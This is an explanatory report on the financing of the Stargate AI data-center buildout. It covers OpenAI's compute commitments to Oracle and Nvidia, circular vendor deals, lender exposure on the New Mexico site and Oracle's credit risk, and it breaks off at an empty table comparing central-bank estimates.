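# Economists and financial analysts on Stargate: spending, circular deals and the risk to taxpayers

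## What is Stargate, and can OpenAI pay for what it ordered from Oracle?

Stargate is a program to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that he appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing power. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting immediately with $100 billion. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, which S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) identifies as an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank took responsibility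 for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The announcement contains no federal grant, loan or guarantee.

The $500 billion was an intended total, spread across several companies. In the part of the program that involves Oracle, developers typically put up the buildings and own them. Oracle leases the space, buys the chips and runs the machines, and OpenAI rents the finished computing power. Oracle and the developers bear most of the capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. They have to spend this money before OpenAI starts paying rent, so they depend heavily on OpenAI being able to pay.

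### The $300 billion order

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027. The order was for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity (the industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw). Fierce Network's *Oracle's massive OpenAI deal raises equally big questions* linked the order to the companies' work on Stargate.

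Spread evenly over five years, OpenAI's $300 billion order from Oracle comes to $60 billion a year. That was about five times OpenAI's revenue, which was then running at about $12 billion a year, according to Nolan in *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’*. OpenAI did not expect to make a profit until 2029.

The $60 billion is only an average. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Fierce Network that the total was not an "iron-clad, day-one" number. Dekate said contracts like this usually ramp up in stages, with minimum-use tiers and points where the two sides can renegotiate. The companies had not published the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI would owe a minimum payment if it used less than planned.

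### Why Oracle's shares jumped

Oracle's revenue for the quarter to August 2025 rose 12% to $14.9 billion, slightly less than Wall Street had expected, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*. Investors focused instead on Oracle's contract backlog, the value of signed sales that it has not yet delivered or collected payment for, which it reports as "remaining performance obligations". Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% in a year. Management credited four contracts with three customers, in a statement quoted in UBB Cluj's *Strong Cloud and Infrastructure growth, while RPO explodes over 350% for Oracle*.

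OpenAI's $300 billion order appears to account for nearly all of the jump. Oracle later reported a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May 2026, up 363% in twelve months, which implies a backlog of about $138 billion in May 2025. It therefore grew by roughly $317 billion over the summer of 2025.

Oracle also forecast that its cloud infrastructure business would bring in $144 billion a year by fiscal 2030. That would make it about the size of Google Cloud, according to Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?*. Morningstar's analysts had not expected anything like this but were fairly confident in the forecast. Oracle's shares rose 36%, the largest one-day gain in the company's history.

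However, a backlog is not guaranteed income, because customers can delay, renegotiate or cancel parts of what they have signed, as Nolan explained. Oracle also has to buy and install the chips before it can bill anyone for using them. A year later, Oracle reported a backlog of $664 billion but expected only 13% of it, about $86 billion, to turn into revenue within twelve months, according to the investment blogger Mark (2026) in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*.

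### What the doubters said in 2025

In a bubble, investment and asset prices are well above what later income can justify. Altman himself had said that summer that parts of the private market for AI companies might be in one. The Oracle order was a specific contract that other people could cite, and Nolan collected their reactions.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the deal "peak bubble" and said that OpenAI did not have the money. Ed Zitron, a technology writer who was also already a skeptic, estimated that OpenAI would need $250 billion of new funding within four years to honor the contract. He also thought that Oracle could not physically build the data centers in time. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said he was not a skeptic but found investors' confusion very understandable, because OpenAI was promising $300 billion before it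 had won approval to become a for-profit company.

Ophir Gottlieb, who runs the research firm Capital Market Laboratories, asked how Oracle could buy the chips and take on more debt for a customer with $10 billion in revenue and $60 billion a year to pay. Gottlieb called OpenAI's payments capital spending, but they are rent, and Oracle is the one doing the capital spending. If anything, this makes the worry worse, since Oracle spends first and collects later. Some analysts also warned that Oracle had tied too much of its future to one unproven customer.

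Jack Gold, an independent technology analyst, was less worried. Gold told Fierce Network that Oracle gets paid for hosting whether or not OpenAI makes a profit, and that investors seemed willing to give OpenAI almost unlimited money. But this assumed that funding markets don't collapse and OpenAI doesn't back out. The skeptics were mostly worried about those same two risks, so it's not clear how much they and Gold disagreed.

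In response, an OpenAI spokesman told the Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that demand for AI exceeded the supply of computing and that every dollar of infrastructure went to serving customers (repeated in Fortune, 2025). Oracle (2026) still reported in September 2026 that demand was growing faster than supply.

The shortage seems to be real. In that same quarter Oracle's customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips, and Oracle renewed or resold capacity at prices 20% higher than before, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. But a shortage shows only that customers want more computing than is available at current prices. OpenAI can be short of computing and still lose money on the AI services it sells. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

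### OpenAI's revenue a year later

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Two much larger figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue have also circulated, $50 billion and $70 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how AI stocks fell in October when the lower figure came out. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) uses an example to explain that the gap comes from accounting. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records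 only its own share of some sales like this. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. The $50 billion figure is better for judging whether OpenAI can pay Oracle, because OpenAI can't spend the provider's cut on rent.

The $50 billion is an annualized figure, which often means one month's sales multiplied by twelve, and analysts think the measure can be misleading, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The table compares the average yearly cost of the Oracle contract with several measures of OpenAI's revenue.

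| Measure of OpenAI's revenue | Revenue per year | Oracle's $60 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized, as of September 2025 (Nolan) | $12 billion | 5.0 |
| Annualized, start of 2026 (KSL) | $20 billion | 3.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four (The Straits Times) | $40 billion | 1.5 |
| Annualized, September 2026 (KSL) | almost $50 billion | 1.2 |

This large change in a year greatly weakens the simplest objection from 2025, that the order was absurd next to OpenAI's sales. If revenue keeps growing at anything like this rate, it will pass $60 billion a year before the Oracle contract is far along.

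### Losses and funding

OpenAI still spends more than twice its revenue. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Relative to revenue, the loss shrank from about $1.50 per dollar to $1.09. The adjusted figure excludes pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Excluding it makes the loss look smaller, but is reasonable when judging whether OpenAI can pay its bills, because paying staff in shares uses no cash.

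Investors have covered the gap so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 from backers that included its chip supplier Nvidia. It reportedly raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and up to $9 billion more could follow (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). OpenAI had forecast that it would burn $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, The Decoder reported from internal documents. The $133 billion raised would cover that forecast total of $82 billion, assuming the backers pay in full.

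The forecasts may be too low, however. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss reached $21 billion in just two quarters, while its forecast cash burn for the whole year was $25 billion, though the two measures are different. The Oracle contract also runs for about five years from 2027, well beyond the period that OpenAI's current money covers. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so it will be asking public investors for money in the year the Oracle payments begin.

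### The rest of the bill

Oracle is one of several suppliers to OpenAI. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of computing deals over eight years, according to Fortune. The venture investor Tunguz separately estimated $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035 and calculated the revenue OpenAI would need to support it. Tunguz estimates that OpenAI will spend $173 billion in 2029. If computing takes 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving a gross margin of 70%, OpenAI would need $577 billion of revenue that year ($173 billion divided by 0.30), roughly the revenue Tunguz expects Google to have.

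The $577 billion figure depends heavily on the assumed margin. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin had fallen to 33%, according to The Decoder. At that margin, revenue of about $258 billion would cover the same $173 billion in computing bills, but leave far less for everything else. So the $577 billion is better read as the revenue of a healthy software company with those bills than as the minimum OpenAI needs to avoid default.

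Early in 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, down from its original commitment of $1.4 trillion over eight years. Futurism described the new figure as well under half of the original, which overstates the cut because the two totals cover different periods. At an even pace, the original commitment would be $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over five years. The new target is a bit less than a third below that, and the cut is smaller if the original bills were due to rise over time.

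A lower spending target does not cancel contracts either. In July 2026 The Information still counted more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, a figure Deutscher cites. Even the lower target is $120 billion a year if OpenAI spreads it over five years, well over twice its annualized revenue in September. The Oracle multiple in the table therefore makes OpenAI's position look better than it is.

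### Oracle's side

Oracle's backlog of future sales stood at $664 billion at the end of August 2026, $209 billion more than a year before. Oracle did not break the total down by customer. The latest split is from late 2025, when OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion of a $523 billion backlog, or 57%, according to Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. If the order is still about that size, OpenAI's share has fallen to around 45%, which still leaves Oracle very exposed to one loss-making customer.

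The newer contracts also look safer for Oracle. In most of the contracts behind the growth in the first half of 2026, the customer either paid for the chips in advance or supplied them. Verdict puts the value of this hardware at $75 billion, which Oracle does not have to raise.

Doubts about construction have weakened too. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of data center capacity in the quarter to August 2026, and almost three times as much AI capacity as in the quarter before. At that pace, Oracle would take a little over five quarters to deliver 4.5 gigawatts if all its new capacity went to OpenAI, but some will go to other customers. Zitron's claim that the sites could not be ready in time now looks doubtful, although nobody can settle it before 2027. Brundage's objection no longer applies because OpenAI has completed its change of legal form.

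Oracle's cash position is less comfortable. In the same quarter, its operations brought in a record $23 billion, helped by customer prepayments, but capital expenditure left it $5 billion short. That implies capex of about $28 billion in three months, nearly four times its cloud infrastructure revenue of $7.4 billion. Oracle has borrowed heavily to fund this spending, and it sold $20 billion of new shares during the quarter. KSL's *Oracle rises as AI-fueled backlog growth deflects spending worries* reported that the growing backlog eased some of investors' concerns, but that analysts still thought a recovery in cash flow was far off.

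If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would try to rent the machines to someone else. Management says it can move capacity between clients within hours, according to Rallies, and with 97.9% of its chips in use, Oracle would find tenants today for a modest amount of capacity. But 4.5 gigawatts is more than five times what Oracle delivered in that whole quarter. OpenAI would also be most likely to miss its payments because customers were buying less AI than it had hoped, or paying less for it, and Oracle would then be looking for new tenants just as other AI companies were cutting back. Rallies also cites a Goldman Sachs warning that data center occupancy will peak in late 2026, before the OpenAI contract starts.

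## Do Nvidia's deals with OpenAI make demand for chips look larger than it is?

Much of the money that Oracle and other companies spend on data centers for OpenAI goes to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Nvidia has also funded OpenAI and backed it with credit. Such deals are circular because a supplier funds or guarantees a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. Critics worry that Nvidia is paying for part of its own sales and that its revenue therefore overstates demand for AI.

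### The $100 billion plan

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for OpenAI. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as the systems came online. The first $10 billion was due when the first gigawatt was running, so OpenAI and its partners would have to find the money for that gigawatt elsewhere. Nvidia's investment would then help pay for the next one.

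Nvidia put the total cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at roughly $50 billion to $60 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). New Street Research, a Wall Street research firm, expected OpenAI to spend $35 billion buying or leasing Nvidia's chips for every $10 billion Nvidia invested (Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*). Nvidia planned to invest $10 billion per gigawatt, so New Street's estimate implies about $35 billion of chips per gigawatt.

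| Money for one gigawatt | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 50 to 60 |
| Nvidia's investment | 10 |
| Money OpenAI and its partners must find elsewhere | 40 to 50 |
| Spending on Nvidia's chips | about 35 |
| Spending on buildings, power and everything else | 15 to 25 |

Nvidia's money covers at most a fifth of the cost, so the circular deals can't fund themselves. Each dollar from Nvidia requires another four or five from customers, lenders or other investors.

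The plan was still attractive for Nvidia, whether or not OpenAI's shares were a good investment. Nvidia's chips cost it about 25 cents per dollar of sales, going by the gross margin in the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August, so $35 billion of chips would cost it about $9 billion to make. Even if its $10 billion of OpenAI shares became worthless, Nvidia would be about $16 billion ahead on each gigawatt, before tax and other running costs.

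Nvidia's backing can also help a customer borrow. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared this to parents co-signing a mortgage. Start-ups building data centers have often paid interest as high as 15%, Kahn reported, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and Nvidia's support brought OpenAI's rate closer to the lower range. If lenders would have refused the loans without that support, the whole $35 billion chip sale depends on Nvidia's $10 billion.

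The two companies never carried out the plan in full. Nvidia warned within weeks that the plan might not lead to a final agreement (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Says There's No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed*). In December its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the deal was still unsigned (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into the funding round that OpenAI closed in March 2026. In July 2026 Nvidia valued all its shares in private companies, including OpenAI, at $47.9 billion, less than half the amount planned for OpenAI alone.

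### The charge of circularity

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote that the deal announced in September would "clearly fuel 'circular' concerns". Goldberg called such deals "bubble-like behavior".

Nvidia made similar deals with companies that rent out its chips. One is CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI. By September 2025 Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave and had promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell. CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips, for about $7.5 billion by Kahn's estimate. Another company, Lambda, bought Nvidia chips with a loan secured by the chips themselves, and Nvidia then agreed to rent about 10,000 of them back for $1.3 billion over four years.

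Nvidia has since expanded this kind of support. Under agreements it introduced in 2026, cloud companies buy its chips and Nvidia promises to pay for any capacity they fail to sell to others. These promises totaled $32 billion in October, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. They are probably the clearest way for Nvidia to make demand look larger than it is, since a cloud company can order chips without having found anyone else to use them. But cloud companies can sell the capacity to other customers who pay more, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. The total was down from $36 billion in July, which is consistent with outside customers taking up some of the capacity, although Nvidia may also have used part of it.

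Critics often compare these deals with the telecom boom around 2000. Equipment makers such as Cisco, Nortel and Lucent lent money to telecom start-ups, which used it to buy their equipment. Kahn wrote that just before the crash, Cisco and Nortel had given customers financing worth more than 10% of their own annual revenue. For the five largest makers, such financing exceeded 123% of their combined earnings. The start-ups had installed far more cable and switching equipment than anyone needed, and when many of them failed, the makers lost the loans and the customers. Networking equipment businesses lost more than 90% of their value over the next decade.

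In August 2026 Nvidia reported equity investments of $99 billion and guarantees of up to $108.5 billion. Together these equal roughly 54% of a year's revenue at that quarter's rate, around five times the 10% level that Cisco and Nortel had passed. They equal about 87% of a year's profit, which is below the telecom makers' 123%. The profit comparison is more favorable because Nvidia keeps 62 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. Both comparisons probably overstate Nvidia's exposure to its customers, because some of the investments are in companies that aren't customers and most of the guarantees have yet to take effect.

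Some telecom companies went beyond lending. Global Crossing, which ran fiber-optic networks, bought services from other companies while they bought goods of equal value from it. These trades raised reported revenue on both sides without any real gain. Nothing in Nvidia's deals with OpenAI resembles this, because OpenAI gets working chips and uses them to serve paying customers.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue could be its own money?

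When Kahn wrote in September 2025, circular deals appeared to account for a small share of Nvidia's revenue. But Osmonbekov reported that Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier.

Nvidia's revenue over the same nine months was about $294 billion. If all $58.1 billion had come back as chip orders, it would account for about a fifth of that revenue. The true share must be lower, since the companies spend some of the money on other things and some don't buy Nvidia's chips at all. But this calculation leaves out loans that customers could get only with Nvidia's backing.

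Nvidia has also extended its payment terms, giving some large customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days, and that customers owed it $63 billion in July. This is also vendor financing, but these customers could easily borrow elsewhere, so it affects when Nvidia gets paid more than whether it makes the sale.

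### The case for the deals

Morningstar's analysts argued in *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* that investors should watch these deals but had no reason for alarm. They wrote that OpenAI would probably buy Nvidia's chips anyway, and they knew of nothing obliging it to spend Nvidia's investment on those chips. They added that Nvidia had a lot of spare cash and was well placed to judge which AI companies were promising. They also argued that Nvidia would only hurt itself by selling CoreWeave too many chips, because it had promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

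Morningstar did see a risk that a supplier with influence over its customer could push extra chips onto it to meet a quarterly sales target. This would be more plausible if Nvidia owned a large part of OpenAI. Nvidia doesn't seem close to that, since its $30 billion bought a small stake in a company that investors now value at $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI also has a deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, that lets OpenAI acquire AMD shares when it reaches certain milestones. Morningstar considered this deal less circular, because OpenAI might not spend any gains from the shares on more AMD chips.

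Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, denied that its support for OpenAI was circular financing. He said Nvidia was using "its scale and long-term visibility" to secure sites that OpenAI could upgrade with each new generation of chips. This explains what Nvidia gains but doesn't refute the charge, because a supplier can secure a site for a customer who later doesn't need it.

Nvidia's better defense is that it can't make enough chips. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that customers' forecasts implied sales would double the following year, but that it expected growth of about 70% because supply was short. It also said that every cloud company it served was using its chips at full capacity. A company that can't meet demand gains little from paying for more of it today. However, some of the forecast demand comes from customers that Nvidia finances, and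 the shortage may end before the data centers it is now backing open in 2028 and later.

Nvidia may also be using its money to keep rivals out. OpenAI can buy chips from AMD, so a deal that makes OpenAI choose Nvidia's raises Nvidia's sales but not necessarily the total number of chips sold.

Supplier credit is common in many industries and usually harmless. A tractor maker that lends to a farmer gets its money back from the harvest, and the sale reflects real demand for food. The loan becomes dangerous if the harvest doesn't earn enough to repay it, because the maker has then booked a sale that nobody outside the deal will pay for. OpenAI's equivalent of the harvest is what people and businesses pay for its AI services, which still covers less than half of its costs. Investors and lenders cover the rest.

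By this test, chip sales are running ahead of what OpenAI's customers currently pay for, though the gap is shrinking relative to OpenAI's size. Nvidia funds part of the gap, but other investors fund much more, so it would exist even without circular deals. Danni Hewson, head of financial analysis at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) for *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that the biggest test was whether the investments eventually produce decent returns, which nobody can know yet.

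### The Ohio guarantee

In August 2026 Nvidia made a much larger commitment to OpenAI, this time as a guarantee instead of cash. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank owns, is building a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will own and run the campus, and OpenAI will lease it for up to 20 years. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing there, with limited exceptions. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already include OpenAI.

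Nvidia's guarantee is capped at $105 billion and covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of a planned 8. The Wall Street Journal and CNBC had earlier reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day when that figure came out in July, according to Hong. The smaller guarantee leaves more of the risk with SB Energy and its lenders.

The guarantee covers defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments, and a minimum value for the finished site. According to Nvidia's filing, this value consists of data center, power and transmission costs. The guarantee does not cover the full cost of the campus or everything OpenAI owes.

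SB Energy will build the site in nine phases, and Nvidia's guarantee grows as each phase is finished and its lease begins. The first phase should be ready in 2028. SB Energy can't claim the guaranteed value of a building that isn't ready for use, so Nvidia carries little of the risk that construction fails.

If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, or start a sale of the site. Otherwise it pays the difference between the guaranteed value and what SB Energy can recover by re-leasing or selling. If a phase had a guaranteed value of $12 billion, roughly the average across the nine, and SB Energy could recover only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe about $5 billion, though the exact formula is confidential.

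Several terms limit Nvidia's risk further. The maximum payment falls over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI has also promised to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but if OpenAI can't pay its rent, it probably can't repay Nvidia either. Nvidia warns in the filing that it may not recover the money promptly or in full.

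### Why Nvidia's losses would come together

When Nvidia invests in a company, it pays upfront, can lose no more than it paid, and profits if the company does well. A guarantee of OpenAI's payments requires no cash upfront. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI fails to, and its main reward is the chip sales.

Nvidia's risk, like Oracle's, is that OpenAI would probably default in a slump, when new tenants are hard to find. Nvidia would then owe more on the guarantee just as its chip sales fell.

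Nvidia's shares in AI companies would lose value too. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed", meaning that a slowdown would hurt both its sales and its investments. In the first half of its fiscal year, gains on shares made up $23.7 billion, or 17%, of its profit before tax, and most of these gains were on shares it had not sold. By July, Nvidia had also committed to $279 billion of supply and manufacturing capacity, and it may not be able to cancel all of this if its customers stop buying.

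The Ohio deal still looks worthwhile for Nvidia on its projections. Huang said the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring in as much as $200 billion of revenue. At Nvidia's current margin, about $150 billion of that would remain after the cost of making the chips, which is more than the whole guarantee. Chip sales and the guarantee should also grow together as SB Energy finishes each phase, so an early default would leave Nvidia with fewer sales but also a much smaller bill. However, $200 billion is the top of Huang's range, and OpenAI or its partners still have to raise the money to buy the chips.

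In November 2026 Nvidia reported that its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, $9.5 billion more than a quarter earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio site accounts for $105 billion of the $118 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by that date.

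Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October. At that rate, less than six months' profit would cover the full $118 billion. Nvidia is very unlikely to owe the full amount at once, because the Ohio guarantee builds up over several years. But if Nvidia ever had to pay most of it, its profits would probably be far lower than they are today.

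## Who lent the money for the data centers, and who loses if the rent is not paid?

Lenders to Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in New Mexico, rely on Oracle's promise to pay rent and have no guarantee like Nvidia's in Ohio. Oracle's promise helped the developers borrow about $18 billion from roughly 20 banks in 2025, according to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026). Oracle in turn counts on OpenAI's payments to cover the rent.

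The developer belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl. An unnamed source in Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) said Blue Owl has put in about $3 billion of its own money. That means lenders supplied about six of every seven dollars. The source also said that Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances and has to pay the costs of the debt. If that's right, the banks are in effect lending to Oracle, though the loan doesn't count as Oracle's debt.

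### Who would lose first?

If OpenAI missed a payment, Oracle would still owe the rent, so Oracle's shareholders would take the first loss. The developer and the banks would still get their money, and Oracle would look for another customer for the computing power.

The lenders would be at risk of losing money only if Oracle stopped paying too. Blue Owl would then have to find a new tenant or sell the site, and it would lose its whole $3 billion before the lenders lost anything. The table shows how much Blue Owl and the lenders would each lose at different sale prices. It assumes the developer had spent all $21 billion and leaves out unpaid interest and legal costs.

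| Sale price of the site | Blue Owl's loss | Lenders' loss | Share of the loan lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21 billion | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| $18 billion | $3 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $15 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | 17% |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion | 44% |

Banks often sell parts of large loans to investment funds and insurers, which bear these losses instead. The Jupiter loan has recently traded at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). A lender who sells at that price takes a loss of about 10% to get rid of the risk.

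### Oracle's force majeure notice

In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, citing possible delays in securing power. Companies use such notices to delay or escape obligations when something beyond their control goes wrong. The project had also met local opposition, and New Mexico's land commissioner had rejected part of its plans that summer.

In the notice, Oracle reserved the right to put off the full rent if the site isn't ready in 2028 as planned, but it did not cancel the lease. Until the site is finished, Oracle pays a lower rent, which gives Blue Owl a return of 9% a year on its $3 billion, against about 11% afterward, a difference of roughly $60 million a year. Blue Owl would still collect the higher rent for the full term, only later, so the notice by itself costs it little. Reuters' source also said that securing power was Oracle's job under the contract,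 which might make it harder for Oracle to argue that the delay was beyond its control.

Oracle's shares fell about 4% anyway, and the price of credit default swaps on its debt rose. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, so a higher price means investors see more risk. Bonds that financed other data centers leased to Oracle also fell, but partly recovered by the end of the day.

Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Prices of very long bonds fall a lot whenever interest rates rise, so a price that low doesn't by itself mean Oracle is close to default. A bond with 29 years left that pays 6% a year would trade at about 77 cents if investors wanted a return of 8%. Some of that extra return compensates investors for Oracle's risk, and some reflects higher interest rates everywhere.

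Analysts at RBC Capital Markets took the notice as a sign that Oracle saw enough risk to want legal protection. Johnathan Owen, a bond manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, was less concerned, telling Peck that a company wouldn't want to pay rent on a project that doesn't exist yet. Peck added that bondholders might take some comfort from big tech companies having room to push back on their commitments. Oracle said the notice did not mean it was exiting and that both sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

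The milder reading of the notice itself seems right. But Oracle's ability to postpone rent payments, which reassures its bondholders, should worry the developers' lenders, who were expecting that money.

### How safe is Oracle?

The credit rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB- in July 2026, according to Dubitsky, a credit analyst who had warned in December 2025 of a downgrade. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, one step above "junk". In September, Peck said Oracle had the lowest rating of the big cloud companies. Another cut would matter more than the last one because it would turn Oracle's bonds into junk, and many funds and insurers that can hold few or no junk bonds would have to sell.

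Dubitsky thinks Oracle's credit rating should already be six steps lower. Oracle has $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of binding leases and equipment orders. Dubitsky puts Oracle's obligations at 9.3 times its yearly earnings, when an investment-grade company's should be about 3 times. Dubitsky concludes that Oracle's balance sheet is "constructed to fail" without a small miracle.

Traders in credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, are worried too. On November 12, insuring Oracle's debt cost around 3% of the insured amount per year. Traders often assume that lenders recover 40% after a default. On that assumption, the price implies a default risk of about 5% a year (3% divided by the 60% that lenders would lose). The real risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also want a profit for taking the risk.

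Dubitsky's leverage figure depends heavily on how future commitments are counted. Oracle will owe rent on the unbuilt data centers for many years, but it will also earn money from them, and its current earnings don't include that income. Counting the costs without the income would make any fast-growing company look heavily indebted. Dubitsky would presumably answer that much of the income has to come from OpenAI, which is losing money. The disagreement therefore depends on whether OpenAI can pay.

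Oracle said on November 20 that its latest share and bond sales, together with planned vendor financing, fully funded it to deliver the OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). This answers the older worry that Oracle would run out of money halfway through construction, but it doesn't help if Oracle finishes the data centers and OpenAI can't afford them.

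### Chips that age faster than the debt

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, accused big tech companies of overstating their profits. He objected to how they used depreciation, the accounting method that spreads an asset's cost over the years a company expects to use it.

If a company buys a chip for $30,000 and expects it to last six years, it records a cost of $5,000 a year. If it expects the chip to last three years, it records $10,000 a year, and its profit is $5,000 lower in each of those years. The cash it paid is the same either way. But if the company chose six years and the chip is worthless after three, it has to write off the remaining $15,000 at once.

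Burry thought AI chips stay competitive for only two or three years, while most of the companies assumed five or six. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Oracle would overstate its 2028 profit by about 27%.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers assume a life of four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips it released in 2020 were still busy. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when a contract for some older chips ended, another customer rented them at 95% of the original price. Burry answered that a chip can be busy without being profitable, since older chips use more electricity for the same work. Amazon had taken a small step toward Burry's view by cutting the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was changing so quickly.

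A year later, the evidence favors the companies. In the summer of 2026, Oracle was renewing or reselling capacity at higher prices and nearly all its chips were in use, which would be strange if older chips were close to worthless. But the shortage of new chips also raises the value of old ones. Burry's estimate runs to 2028, and prices for older chips could drop quickly if supply catches up with demand before then.

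Oracle has a bigger mismatch between its leases and its order from OpenAI. In late 2025 it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers, with terms of 15 to 19 years. OpenAI's order runs for about five years. After the order ends, Oracle will still owe a decade or more of rent. To cover that rent, it will need OpenAI to renew or other customers to take OpenAI's place. If chips last six years, Oracle would also have to replace them four or five times before its 2055 bonds come due.

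Jupiter's lenders probably face less of the risk that the chips lose value, because Oracle normally buys the chips and the developer borrows for the buildings. Other lenders have accepted chips as collateral. Feeley (2026) warns in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers) is financing the boom against collateral with "a short clock". Those lenders need to be repaid within a few years, before the chips lose most of their value.

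### How much debt is there in total?

João Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, complained in August 2026 that the US Federal Reserve did not know who was financing the AI boom (*The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*). The Fed gave a partial answer in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, the first to include a section on data center debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Bank of England published its own estimates two weeks later, summarized in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), but it measured different things from the Fed.

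| What the central bank measured | Amount | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
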